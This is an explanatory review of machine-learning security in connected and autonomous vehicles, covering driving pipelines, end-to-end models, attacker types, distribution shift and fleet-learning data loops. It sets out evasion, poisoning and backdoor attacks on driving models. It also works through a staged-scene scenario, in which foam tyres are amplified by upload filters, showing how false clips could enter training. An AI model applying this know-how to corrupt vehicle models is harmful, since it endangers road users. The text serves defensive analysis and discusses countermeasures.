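# Security of machine learning in connected and autonomous vehicles: the open research problems

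## What are the parts of a connected, learning vehicle, and who might attack them?

A connected and autonomous vehicle (CAV) at least partly drives itself and exchanges data with other vehicles, road infrastructure or its maker. Much of its driving software consists of machine-learning models. A training process adjusts millions of numbers inside a model until it reliably picks out pedestrians, for example, in example images, so no engineer has to write down what a pedestrian looks like. The American company Waymo runs taxis with nobody at the wheel, which had driven more than 200 million miles by 2026 (Waymo, *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2026).

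Car security has long meant keeping intruders out of the car's computers. Learned models add a different problem, because an attacker may be able to manipulate them without touching those computers, by changing the scene in front of the camera or the training data. The models are also hard to inspect. *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 report by Dede, Naydenov and colleagues for the European Union's cybersecurity agency and the European Commission's research centre, explains that they follow implicit rules derived from statistics over large collections of data. Nobody can check such rules line by line.

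### From the sensors to the brakes

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off hours. The child had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator, recorded one injury and opened an evaluation. Waymo said the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact (quoted in Education Week, 2026). Nothing suggests an attack, but the crash is a good example because an event like this uses every part of the driving software in quick succession.

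The textbook version of that software is a modular pipeline, in which separate programs each pass their results to the next. Waymo's own software is a hybrid, described below. The pipeline starts with the sensors. Cameras pick up colour and shape, which the car needs for signs and traffic lights. Lidar sends out laser pulses and builds a three-dimensional outline of the scene from the reflections. Radar measures how fast things move and keeps working in heavy rain, fog or dust. While the child is behind the SUV, none of these sensors detects much of her.

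Perception turns the raw data into a list of objects, such as a pedestrian a few metres ahead and to the right, moving left. Neural networks do most of this work. A tracking program links the detections from one moment to the next, so that the same pedestrian remains a single entry on the list. A localisation program works out where the car is, often by comparing the scene with a detailed map.

Prediction then forecasts where each object will be over the next several seconds, including whether the child will stop at the edge of the SUV or keep running. A model can estimate this from recordings of how people and vehicles have moved before. Planning picks a path and a speed for the car, in this case hard braking, and control converts the plan into commands for steering, throttle and brakes. A trained model that sets the path, steering, braking or speed is called a learned controller. The amount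 of machine learning in these later stages varies from car to car. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) notes that any module may mix machine learning with older signal processing and computer vision.

An error early in the driving pipeline can affect every later stage. If perception misses a child, prediction can't forecast her movement and planning won't brake for her. But if perception misses her in one camera frame and detects her in the next, the tracker can fill in the missing frame and the car still brakes. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of attacks on driving AI, therefore separates component-level results, which concern a single model, from system-level results, which concern what the whole vehicle does.

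### One network in place of the chain

An end-to-end driving model uses one trained network, or a chain of networks trained together, to turn sensor data into a driving path or a command, without hand-offs between separately designed modules. Training adjusts every part of the network to reduce the error in the final output, so nobody has to decide in advance that the model needs a category such as "pedestrian". Engineers at the chip company NVIDIA showed in 2016 that a network could steer from camera images alone. Since then, these models have changed mostly in scale. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a common two-step method: the model is first trained to imitate human drivers in recordings from large fleets, and then trained through a system of rewards (reinforcement learning) on rare and dangerous situations, many of them simulated.

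End-to-end designs are now in commercial use. Tesla switched to one in 2024, when version 12 of its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single network. Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) lists 1.28 million active FSD subscriptions, up from 0.85 million a year earlier. In 2022, Shen and colleagues described end-to-end designs as "only for demonstration purposes". Industry preferred modules at the time because they are easier to debug and interpret and leave room for hard-coded safety rules.

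Other carmakers are following, some by buying the model from a supplier. Wayve, a London company that licenses an end-to-end driving model to carmakers, has launched supervised rides there with Uber (Wayve, 2026). Nissan has a deal to use Wayve's technology in its next driver-assistance system (GreenFleet, *Nissan to introduce AI driver assistance tech from Wayve*). Popa reported in September that Mercedes will fit the software within two years (*Mercedes-Benz is putting a British AI driver into its production cars*, 2026). The first private cars with Wayve's software should go on sale in 2027 (CleanTechnica, 2026). In March 2026, Nebot and Berrio Perez expected the American carmaker Rivian to introduce supervised end-to-end driving that year, and Mercedes to do so in a separate project with NVIDIA.

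Some companies pair an end-to-end model with other software. NVIDIA runs its end-to-end model, Alpamayo, beside a conventional stack, and Nikkei Business' *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026) describes an arbitration layer that compares the paths from the two and selects one. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that learns end to end but still produces explicit objects and a map of the road, and a separate validation layer that checks each path the model proposes. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points out that this makes Waymo's system less different from Tesla's than is usually assumed. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), however, Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, warns that rivals' reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces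 risks. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, but the concern is also reasonable from a security point of view, because a second program can compare a list of objects with the radar data, while a network that goes straight from pixels to steering may produce no intermediate output to check.

### Who is watching the road

The damage from an attack also depends on whether a person is ready to take over. The engineering body SAE sorts driving automation into six levels. At level 0 the car at most gives warnings. At level 1 it controls either steering or speed, and at level 2, as with Tesla's supervised FSD, it controls both. The driver must watch the road throughout at both levels. At level 3 the driver may look away but must take over on request. A level 4 car, such as Waymo's, needs no driver, but only inside its operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather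 and other conditions it is designed for. Level 5 has no such limits. An ODD can be narrow. According to Popa, Mercedes' level 3 system, Drive Pilot, works at up to 95 km/h in the right-hand motorway lane, behind another vehicle and above 4 degrees Celsius.

### Wires, radio and the maker's servers

When the software issues a command to brake, the command has to reach the brakes through the car's internal networks. These networks connect electronic control units (ECUs), small computers that each control something such as the brakes, lights or engine. A modern car has more than 100 of them (Qayyum, Usama and colleagues, 2019, *Securing Connected & Autonomous Vehicles*). The best-known network is the Controller Area Network (CAN), a shared line that connects many ECUs. An attacker who can send messages on the CAN may not need to fool a learned model. Researchers have trained models to detect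 such intruders from CAN traffic, but attackers can try to fool those models too.

V2X (vehicle-to-everything) covers radio messages between a vehicle and other vehicles, roadside units or networks. Vehicles regularly broadcast their identity, position, speed and acceleration. A van on the far side of the SUV might have had the child in view and could, in principle, have sent a warning before the Waymo's sensors detected her. A malicious sender could also send a false warning about a child in the road.

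The vehicle also connects to the maker's servers. It uploads data from the road and downloads over-the-air software updates, including retrained models. In fleet learning, the maker uses data or model updates from many vehicles on the road to improve its driving model. In one variant, federated learning, the vehicles keep their recordings, train on them locally and send only model updates to a server, which combines them. In *Machine learning and blockchain technologies for cybersecurity in connected vehicles*, Ahmad, Zia and colleagues identify risks in both directions. Thieves can steal customer data from the cloud, and a faulty update can make cars malfunction even if nobody has tampered with it.

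### Three kinds of attack on a model

An evasion attack leaves the model alone and changes what it receives. Take a model f that correctly classifies an image x as a stop sign. The attacker wants it to answer t, say "speed limit", and looks for the smallest change δ that does the trick:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) = t

The bars stand for a measure of the change's size, such as the number of pixels that change or the largest change to any single pixel. If the model predicts a steering angle, the attacker instead looks for a small change that pushes the prediction as far as possible from the correct angle. Outside the laboratory, attackers can't edit the camera's pixels, so the change has to be physical. Dede and colleagues added a sticker-like pattern to an image of a "keep right" sign, and a traffic-sign model classified it as "priority road".

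A poisoning attack happens earlier, during training. The attacker changes the training data, or the model updates in a federated system, so that the trained model makes mistakes. For example, an attacker could add recordings of cars that pass double-parked vehicles outside schools without slowing down. A model trained to imitate those recordings may then do the same in every car that receives it.

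A backdoor is a more selective kind of poisoning. The model works normally until it encounters a trigger, which is a pattern, object or movement chosen by the attacker, and then does what the attacker trained it to do. Shen and colleagues list a 2018 attack on an end-to-end driving model in which the trigger appeared on a roadside billboard. Ordinary testing is poor at finding such a backdoor because the model drives normally past every other billboard.

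### Who might do it, and with what

The most obvious goal of an attack is to cause a crash, for instance by making the vehicle ahead disappear from perception, but Shen and colleagues found other goals in the literature. Some attacks hide a stop sign or turn a red light green in the model's output, so that the car breaks traffic law and its owner or maker bears the consequences. Others immobilise the car with a phantom obstacle or a light that seems to stay red, which also blocks the traffic behind it. A few aim to obtain data, such as where the vehicle has been. An attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attacker achieves his goal, so interpreting it requires knowing whether that goal was, for example, to make the model misread a sign or to make the car drive through the junction.

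Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture, weights and training data. A black-box attacker has none of these and can only observe how the system responds. But an input that fools one model often fools another trained on similar data, so a black-box attacker can build a substitute model, find inputs that fool it, and use them against the real system. Grey-box attackers have partial knowledge. Two thirds of the attacks that Shen and colleagues surveyed assumed white-box knowledge, which seems to credit attackers with too much, but the assumption may be becoming more realistic. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe Alpamayo as open source, and when a carmaker builds on a published model, outsiders can practise their attacks on a model similar to the one in the car.

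Perhaps the most useful way to sort attackers is by their access, because it largely determines which attacks they can carry out and how many vehicles they can affect.

| Attacker's access | What the attacker can reach | Attacks this allows | Vehicles at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadside | Signs, road surface, objects, light and radio signals | Evasion, false V2X messages | Those that pass the spot |
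| Owner of one car | Its ECUs and diagnostic port, and the data it uploads | Tampering with the car, poisoning with a small share of the data | That car, or the fleet if the data enter training |
| Member of a training federation | The model updates it sends | Poisoning, backdoors | All that receive the combined model |
| Supplier | Parts, code, data, pre-trained models | Poisoning, backdoors, malicious software | All that contain the product, perhaps from several makers |
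| Intruder in the maker's servers | Training data, models, updates, customer records | All of the above except roadside tricks, plus data theft | Potentially the whole fleet |

A roadside attacker doesn't need to break into anything or understand car electronics, but someone has to place the object by the road, and it works only in that spot. An intruder in the servers could in theory reach every car at once, but would first have to get past the kind of security that companies have practised for decades. The attackers in the middle rows are harder to judge. The owner is a paying customer whose data the maker may want, and a supplier is someone the maker has chosen to trust. Dede and colleagues single out third-party pre-trained models as a new and opaque part of the supply chain.

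In 2021, Dede and colleagues knew of such attacks only from theoretical analyses and from experiments in laboratories and controlled environments, though they thought wider deployment could change this quickly.

### What was open in 2019

Qayyum and colleagues ended their review with seven open research issues, which serve as a starting agenda. Some are more relevant to security than others.

Almost every defence that Qayyum and colleagues reviewed worked against one type of attack but failed against stronger or unfamiliar ones, and most had been tested only on images. Road conditions also keep changing, so they drift away from the past data a model learned from. Qayyum and colleagues treat an adversarial input as the worst case of this drift, because the attacker finds the kind of input that the training data covers least. They suggested reinforcement learning for perception as one possible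 remedy, but considered it impractical at the time. Reinforcement learning has since become a normal stage in training driving models, at least for driving decisions.

The choice of metric determines what counts as an attack. The formula above measures the size of a change in pixels, which only roughly indicates whether a person would notice it. In 2019 nobody had a good formal test for whether a change preserves the meaning of a scene. Privacy is also a security matter, because some attackers want data. A trained model should not reveal information about the drivers, passengers and pedestrians in its training data.

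With distributed data, the link is indirect. Qayyum and colleagues present it as a problem of scale, because vehicles produce and store data in many places while most learning methods assume one central collection. The obvious answer is to let many vehicles take part in training, but that lets in the malicious member from the table above. They also list interpretability, the ability to say why a model gave a certain output, arguing that attackers exploit the lack of it. That argument seems a bit loose, since the attacker's formula works whether or not anybody understands the model. A stronger argument is that defenders need interpretability, because it is hard to find a backdoor in a model nobody can read, or to explain why the model failed.

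Fairness has the least to do with attackers, because any harm can occur without one. The review's example is a study in which pedestrian detectors risked performing worse on people with dark skin, though the models came from academic researchers rather than from cars on the market. Accountability, the related requirement that a model's failures be explainable afterwards, does help anyone who has to tell an attack from an accident.

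The list also looks dated because of what it omits. It mentions poisoned training data only in passing, under changing data. Testing of the complete vehicle is not among the seven issues, although the review discusses test methods elsewhere. Neither omission was strange in 2019, when few end-to-end models were on the road and no million-car fleets were supplying them with data.

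## Why is machine learning hard to fit into a vehicle and its network?

Researchers usually develop a learning method on a fixed collection of data, training a model on one part and testing it on another, with no limit on computing time. Qayyum and colleagues noted in 2019 that such methods are designed for "benign and stationary environments". Roads are neither benign nor stationary, and most of the differences between roads and the conditions these methods are designed for also give an attacker some help.

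### Delay

A car keeps moving while its software computes. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a security check that takes 100 milliseconds costs 3 metres of travel. At 17 mph, the speed of the Waymo in Santa Monica, it costs about 0.8 metres. These figures are illustrative, but the same cost appears in the formula for stopping distance that Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, use:

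d = v² / 2a + vL

Here v is the speed, a is the car's maximum deceleration, and L is the delay between sensing something and acting on it. If a is 8 m/s², a car at 30 m/s needs about 56 metres to brake, and every 100 milliseconds of delay adds another 3 metres.

Delays also impair steering. Weng and Yun added delays to an end-to-end model that drove from single camera images in a simulator. The model completed more than nine in ten routes with delays of up to 100 milliseconds, but fewer than one in ten at 200 milliseconds, when it nearly always hit something. The test had only 12 runs per setting, and the model also issued commands less often at the longer delays, which may explain some of the failures. A system that plans a path several seconds ahead should cope better, because the car can follow the old path while the software computes a new one.

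Large models use up even that margin. *SWIFT* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) needed 0.94 seconds to update the part of its driving model that predicts how a scene will develop. It ran this part on a second processor so that a smaller network could react to new images about every 110 milliseconds. Published speeds can also leave out part of the delay. In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model tested on a real vehicle met a 1.2-second deadline when only its typical computing time was counted, but more than 5% of its plans arrived late when the measurement included getting the images in and the planned path out. General-purpose AI models are slower still. In *DrivingBench* (2026), which had such models drive a Toyota Corolla, the fastest typically took 4.9 seconds to issue a motion command and the slowest took 22.2 seconds.

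An attacker can spend weeks designing a sticker for a road sign, but the car has only a fraction of a second to notice that something is wrong with the sign. Defences that run the model several times, or add a second model to check the first, quickly use up that time. An attacker could also do harm without making the model misread anything, by slowing the software and so increasing L in the formula.

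### Short contacts

Vehicles that learn from each other need connections that last long enough to send something useful. Suppose two cars approach each other at a combined 60 m/s and their radios reach 300 metres. They make contact 300 metres apart, pass, and lose contact when they are 300 metres apart again:

(300 m + 300 m) / 60 m/s = 10 s

A 20-megabyte model is 160 megabits, so sending it at 10 megabits per second takes 16 seconds. The connection breaks when a little more than 60% of the model has been sent. These numbers are also illustrative, and two cars travelling in the same direction might stay in range for minutes. But Qayyum and colleagues list further problems with the vehicle radio of the time, such as no guaranteed quality of service and no limit on how long a vehicle might wait for a free channel. Traffic can also split the network into isolated clusters.

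Engineers can get around much of this by sending updates through the mobile network to a central server, or by making the updates smaller. Some updates will still arrive late or incomplete, or not at all, and the system has to accept this from honest cars. A malicious car that sends odd fragments, or drops out at a convenient moment, is then harder to spot. In direct contact between cars, ten seconds also gives the receiver almost no history by which to judge a stranger. (Honest cars also collect very different data, a separate difficulty for federated learning.)

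### Roads that differ from the training data

The usual argument for trusting a test score assumes that the test examples come from the same distribution as the examples the model will meet in use. If x is what the sensors record and y is the correct answer, then

P_training(x, y) = P_road(x, y)

Distribution shift means this equation fails, for instance when the place, the season or the mix of vehicles changes. This drift was already among the open problems of 2019.

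Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, trained a driving model only on data from Boston and tested it in three districts of Singapore. In Boston, its planned path differed from the human driver's by 0.61 metres on average. In Singapore, the average difference was between 1.06 and 1.32 metres, and the collision rate of the planned paths rose from 0.01% to between 0.10% and 0.51%. This is a hard test because traffic in Singapore keeps left, but carmakers sell the same cars in countries that drive on the left and countries that drive on the right. *Shift & Drift* (2026) attributes such drops in performance partly to planners that memorise features of particular maps or local traffic habits instead of learning general rules of driving.

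Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, changed one condition at a time in a simulator built from real recordings. Moving from country roads to a city, or from day to night, cut success by about 31%, while moderate rain cut it by only about 7%. The most robust models used image features from large networks pre-trained on general pictures, and they were slower. A small network on its own succeeded in 57.2% of unfamiliar conditions and took about 17 milliseconds per decision. The most robust version reached 88.5% but took 2.4 seconds, in which a car at 30 m/s covers about 70 metres. Another version was nearly as robust and much faster, reaching 86.4% in roughly 70 milliseconds.

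For security, the main difficulty is that an unusual input may be an attack or may simply be new. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) tests a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Its unfamiliar cases are cities, weather and manoeuvres missing from the training data, and none are attacks. A detector could score perfectly on such a test and still be unable to tell unfamiliar weather from a manipulated scene.

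Attacks are also presumably rare, which makes things worse. Suppose that one scene in a million contains an attack, and that a detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1% of ordinary scenes. By Bayes' rule, the chance that any given alarm is real is

(0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0001

There would be about 10,000 false alarms for every real one. The numbers are invented, but they show why a car can't stop whenever something looks odd. If engineers make the detector less sensitive to reduce false alarms, an attacker can do more without being detected. An attacker can also wait for fog or snow, when unusual inputs are common.

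Shifts in driving data differ in size. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) reports that a classifier trained to tell one week's driving scenes from another's in the same region was right 53.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Scenes from different regions were easier to tell apart. A carmaker might therefore benefit from defining "normal" separately for each region, but it would then have more models or thresholds to maintain and protect.

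A more ambitious approach lets the model adjust itself while driving. Fang and colleagues compared where their models had expected the car to be with where it actually was, and used the difference to make small corrections. They kept a correction only if it would have improved the earlier prediction. Under heavy image noise, this recovered an average of 36.4% of the lost path accuracy and reversed 30.0% of the increase in collisions, taking about 20 milliseconds per frame. But the method relies on the car's measured position. When they added strong random errors to one model's position and heading, the gain in path accuracy disappeared, although collisions still fell. An attacker who can falsify satellite positioning would instead choose errors that push the corrections in a direction that helps the attack. Self-adjustment would give that attacker a way to change the model's parameters that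 a fixed model doesn't have.

### Requirements that nobody can write down

Engineers can test a brake controller against an exact requirement, such as a maximum time between command and pressure, but nobody can write an equally exact requirement for recognising pedestrians, who may be carrying an umbrella, sitting in a wheelchair or half hidden behind an SUV. In practice, the labelled examples serve as the requirement. Anyone who can alter the examples can therefore alter the requirement, and there may be no other document that shows the change.

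Two interview studies from Sweden describe how developers deal with this. The first, *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023), draws on interviews with ten people across five companies about machine learning in critical systems, mostly for vehicles. It identifies 17 challenges in six groups. Several interviewees had no clear rules for choosing training data. One, who tests automatic driving systems, asked how much of the data should be recorded in darkness, rain or snow. Five said that the safety standards at their companies gave no suitable guidance for machine learning. One of them pointed out that ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, gives acceptable failure rates for hardware but not for software.

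The same uncertainty affects runtime monitors, which are separate checks on a running model that can raise an alarm or hand control to a backup. Five interviewees found it hard to say what a monitor should measure. A model may report 95% confidence, but they didn't know how that number related to the chance that the model was right. Sometimes the obstacle was a supplier that wouldn't explain how its model worked. One interviewee added that a second check on detections also removes some correct ones. Another objected that companies were moving responsibility for safety from the model to the monitor, when it should rest on both.

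The second study, *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023), covered labels as well as data. It drew on 19 participants from three carmakers, a supplier and an annotation company, and then on a workshop with 25 people. One participant described customers who require that the system "never miss a single pedestrian, ever" and leave the supplier to turn this into something feasible. Another didn't know how to measure whether a dataset contained a wide enough variety of children.

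The workshop ranked consistency as the most pressing problem in annotation, though the ranking is weak evidence because consistency received only five of 31 votes (16%), one more than the runners-up. Hundreds of annotators may read the same instructions differently and label the same type of object differently from one image to the next. This matters for security because, if honest annotators regularly disagree, a few deliberately false labels look like ordinary mistakes. A carmaker that buys its labels from outside may also not know how the annotators worked.

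### Test data that repeat the training data

Without an exact requirement, developers depend heavily on a model's score on test data. Data leakage can make that score unreliable. Leakage here means that information from the test data gets into training, usually because the training and test sets contain the same or nearly the same images.

Driving data make this easy to do by accident. A camera records many frames per second, and neighbouring frames look almost identical. Suppose a developer puts 70% of the frames into training at random and keeps 30% for testing. A test frame has two neighbours, and the chance that at least one of them is in the training set is

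1 − 0.3² = 0.91

About nine in ten test frames are nearly identical to a training frame, so the model can do well by memorizing the scene.

For *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten practitioners from two teams at one carmaker. All six who worked directly on data or models had encountered leakage, in industry or in earlier projects. One had made this 70/30 split with images from several vehicles. Others had found the same place in both sets, filmed from different directions. The usual warning sign was a suspiciously high score. The remedies they described were to split by time and place, search for similar images, and keep a fixed test set from somewhere else. Those who had encountered leakage in industry said their teams caught it in pilot work, well before production. This is somewhat reassuring, but people can only report the leaks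 they noticed, and all ten worked for the same company.

Leakage can also hide an attack. If an attacker adds a falsely labelled scene to the data and a random split puts its frames in both the training and test sets, the model learns the false label and its predictions of that label count as correct in testing.

### A decade on the same computer

Cars commonly stay on the road for ten years or more, usually with their original computer. Over-the-air updates can replace the software, within rules that restrict them, but they can't add processing power. Attackers can buy new hardware every year and share what they learn about an old model.

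Computing power is limited even in a new car. In their study of monitors, Heyn and colleagues heard that a car has little to spare, so a monitor must use very little or run on a separate device. Research prototypes often run on more powerful hardware. Wang and colleagues, for example, timed their system on two H20 processors, which NVIDIA makes for data centres. A defence invented in 2032 may need more computing power than a car built in 2026 has. The maker would then have to choose between a weaker defence, an expensive hardware replacement and switching off a feature that customers have paid for.

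Few of these difficulties show up in a static dataset. In the Boston and Singapore tests, the recorded car went where its human driver had steered it, whatever the model planned, so one bad decision could not put the car in a worse position for the next. A detector that finds 99% of manipulated signs in a shuffled image collection might need half a second per image on a car's processor, or raise false alarms all day when it first snows. Testing it for use in vehicles requires running it on a moving vehicle's data, in order, against a deadline and in places it wasn't trained for.

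## How does a fleet learn from its own driving, and where could false data enter?

A carmaker whose driving model does badly on unfamiliar roads needs recordings of those roads, and its customers may already be driving on them. Fleet learning uses recordings from customers' cars to train the model, so the carmaker doesn't own the cars that collect some of its training data or control the scenes they record.

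*System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025), a European patent that Tesla applied for in 2019, describes the whole cycle. A patent covers what a company wants to protect, which may differ from what it runs, but other accounts of Tesla's system broadly match this one.

### From the car to the server and back

The cycle starts with a model that either drives a car or runs in shadow mode, where it receives the camera images and makes predictions but does not control the vehicle. Shapiro explains in *Tesla Unveils Top AV Training Supercomputer Powered by NVIDIA A100 GPUs* that Tesla recorded these predictions and logged the mistakes. Shadow mode lets engineers test a new model on real roads and compare its predictions with the human driver's actions.

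Cars can't upload everything they record. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026), who leads Tesla's AI team, estimates that the company's fleet could produce 500 years of driving data every day, or about 4.4 million hours, and says most of it is boring. An upload filter, which is a rule or classifier on board the car, therefore selects the recordings worth sending.

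In Karpathy's design the filter is a small classifier. (The patent's term is "trigger classifier", but it has nothing to do with the triggers of backdoors.) It saves computing power by reusing work that the driving network has already done. On the way to its final answer, that network turns an image into a long list of numbers, h. The filter multiplies these by its own weights, w, and adds a constant, b:

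score = w · h + b

The car sends the recording if the score exceeds a threshold. For example, a car using a tunnel-exit filter with a threshold of 0.5 would send an image that scores 0.7. Engineers can train a filter on as few as a hundred examples and install it wirelessly without changing the driving software, so a fleet could start collecting pictures of cobblestones within minutes. They can also limit a car to, for example, one recording every 30 minutes, the highest-scoring recording from the same place in the last ten minutes, or recordings made just after the driver switched the automatic system off.

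By 2021, Tesla had 221 hand-written filters running on its cars, according to Dynamically Typed. Partly hidden stop signs were an early target. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* describes how Tesla sent its fleet a model that detected these signs and got back tens of thousands of new examples.

Under Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure*, owners must opt in to Fleet Learning, and cars send video clips of several megabytes "only in limited scenarios". In its *Customer Privacy Notice*, Tesla limits these clips to 30 seconds and promises not to link them to the owner or the vehicle. This protects customers but could also help an attacker, because an engineer who finds a false clip may have no way to identify the car that sent it or to find that car's other clips. A carmaker could in principle count each car's uploads before removing the car's identity.

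The clips then need labels. In 2021 Tesla's labels came from human annotators, radar readings and neural networks too large to run in a car. According to CleanTechnica (2021), such networks processed clips from customers' cars and Tesla's own engineering cars on a server, and an algorithm then produced the final labels. People were still involved in 2025, when Tesla was recruiting staff, with no experience required, to label data "coming directly from the fleet". An end-to-end model also needs labels for the right steering and speed in each situation. Elluswamy mentions the human driver's actions as one source of these labels, so when a model learns by imitation, the customer driving the car is in effect an annotator.

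In the last steps, engineers merge the new clips into the existing collection, set some aside for validation, retrain the model and send it to the cars as an update. The old upload filters then expire because they depend on the internal numbers of the old network. Before release, Tesla also replays past incidents in a simulator that is itself a neural network. In an example from Elluswamy, a car had driven too close to a pedestrian walking a dog, and engineers recreated the scene and checked that the newer model steered away. Engineers can also insert hazards that never occurred, but a person or program has to think of them first.

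### When the operator owns the cars

A robotaxi company doesn't depend on customers' cars for data. Waymo uses an AI program called the Critic to search its driving logs for poor behaviour. Waymo then generates better behaviour for the same situations, trains the driving model on it, and tests the result in simulation before a safety review. Feedback from riders and local communities also helps Waymo find events worth examining. A malicious complaint could waste some of the engineers' time, but it would only direct them to a genuine recording.

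Waymo's approach closes off some routes for an attacker. No stranger owns a car that uploads data, and Waymo generates the corrected behaviour itself instead of copying whoever was driving. But its taxis use public roads, where anybody can stage a scene. The Critic, the simulator and the driving model also share one underlying AI model. If false data corrupted the shared model, the driving model and the Critic that grades it might make the same mistake. This is a good reason to keep a separate validation layer in the car, as Waymo does.

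Motional, another robotaxi developer, describes its training loop in *Technically Speaking* (2021). A large perception system in the cloud processes each recording afterwards, so it can use later frames to interpret earlier ones. If a pedestrian disappears behind a tree and comes out the other side, the cloud system can infer where the pedestrian was in between. When the car's system gives a different answer, Motional can use the cloud system's answer as training data. Motional also collects objects the car missed in a separate dataset and trains on it.

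The method works because the cloud system is usually right. But if a scene fooled the cloud system and not the car, the disagreement would select that scene for training, and the car would learn from the cloud system's wrong label. Automatic labelling also cut Motional's annotation time from weeks to hours, so it could retrain on the same day to deal with an unexpected road closure. Retraining that quickly leaves less time for anyone to notice a bad batch of data.

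Even an operator that owns all its cars relies on data from elsewhere. Waymo used Google's Gemini to train the part of its model that reasons about unusual scenes. Its simulator builds on Genie 3, a model pre-trained on "an extremely large and diverse set of videos" (Waymo, 2026). Tesla runs some clearly marked data-gathering cars of its own, according to its *Fleet Validation Vehicle Privacy Notice* (2023). The two kinds of company therefore differ mainly in how much of their data comes from outsiders.

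### Where false data could enter

| Entry point | Access the attacker needs | A check that helps | What could get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged scene | A place that the fleet's cars pass | Limits on clips from one place | Scenes staged in many places |
| Modified car | One car and its electronics | Signed uploads | False images that enter before signing |
| Automatic labels | A scene that the labelling model misreads | Human review of a sample | Rare errors outside the sample |
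| Bought or public datasets | The publisher's files, or a copy on the way to the maker | File fingerprints | Changes made before publication |
| Downloaded base model | The developer's files, or a copy on the way | File fingerprints, tests of behaviour | A well-hidden backdoor |
| Maker's servers | A stolen login or an insider's rights | Access controls and change logs | An insider whose job is to edit the data |

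The owner of a modified car has physical access to its driving network and upload filter, and may be able to find out which images the filter would send. A maker can give each car a secret key for signing its uploads, which stops someone from using a computer script to imitate a car. The signature doesn't stop false images that enter between the camera and the car's computer, because the computer signs those too. The maker also can't rely on a limit such as one clip every 30 minutes if only the car enforces it, because the owner might remove it.

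Producing convincing false video is harder, because the pictures from a Tesla's eight cameras must agree with each other and with the recorded speed and steering. But it is possible, since Tesla's simulator generates about a minute of consistent video for all eight cameras at 36 frames per second. An outsider would need a comparable model to do the same, or could alter a genuine recording instead.

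An attacker can exploit automatic labelling without breaking into the system, by finding something it reliably mislabels and putting that where cars will film it. Human annotators make mistakes too, but different people tend to make different ones, while a labelling network is likely to repeat its mistake in every similar clip.

Datasets and base models matter because many companies may use the same ones. Motional's public nuScenes dataset contains 1.4 million objects labelled by people, and its later nuPlan dataset contains 1,800 hours of driving labelled entirely by software. A company that downloads a dataset or base model can compare the file's fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents, with the one the publisher lists. This check reveals whether someone changed the file after its release, but it can't detect mistakes or sabotage that were already in the file when the publisher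 released it.

Someone with access to the maker's servers can bypass the upload filter and the reviewers and change labels or the finished model directly. Access controls, backups and requiring a second person to approve changes help against this, but they would not stop the staged scenes, which reach the servers in genuine recordings from honest customers.

### How selection magnifies a few clips

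A staged scene seems a weak form of attack, because a handful of clips should vanish in the enormous output of a fleet. The upload filter changes this. Suppose a fleet records 10 million clips of 30 seconds each, which at Elluswamy's rate would take it less than half an hour. The maker wants examples of tyres lying in the road. There are 1,800 honest clips of tyres, and 200 more come from honest cars that passed soft foam copies left by an attacker. Local drivers have discovered that the copies are harmless and drive straight over them. All the numbers are invented. The staged share of all driving is

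200 / 10,000,000 = 0.002%

If the filter finds every tyre and nothing else, the staged share of the selected clips is

200 / (200 + 1,800) = 10%

Selection has increased the attacker's share 5,000 times. The effect is greatest for rare scenes, and rare scenes are what upload filters are for.

Real filters make mistakes, which at first dilutes the attack. If the filter also sends 8,000 clips that contain no tyre, the staged ones are only 2% of the upload. But in the next step of Karpathy's patent, a person or a more accurate model checks whether each clip shows what the filter was meant to find. This check removes the 8,000 clips, as intended, but keeps the foam tyres because they look like tyres, so the staged share rises back to 10%.

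Review could undo the effect if reviewers watched the driving as well as the object, since they might wonder why so many people drive over tyres without braking. That pattern is easier to notice with all 200 staged clips side by side than one at a time. If 20 annotators share the job evenly, each sees about ten staged clips among 100, possibly weeks apart.

Removing duplicates can work better, depending on what counts as a duplicate. A program that looks for nearly identical images may keep most of the 200 clips, since different cars filmed them from different lanes and in different light. Sorting by place is stricter. Say the honest clips come from 1,500 places and the staged ones from four, and the maker keeps one clip per place. The staged share falls to

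4 / (4 + 1,500) ≈ 0.27%

To reach even 3% again, the attacker would have to stage scenes in about 50 places, which would take more work and increase the risk of getting caught. The patent's ten-minute rule offers less protection if each car applies it separately, because 200 cars can each send their best clip.

Strict sorting reduces the variety of the recordings the maker collects. Several views of one object are useful for training, and the patent includes a way to get more of them. Once enough cars have reported the same kind of thing in one area (Karpathy suggests numbers from 1 to 20), the server can instruct other cars nearby to send their recordings even if their own filters give a low score. This is sensible for a real obstruction, but if the obstruction is staged, the maker's own system collects extra recordings of it. Another 200 such clips would raise the staged share in the example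 from 10% to 18%.

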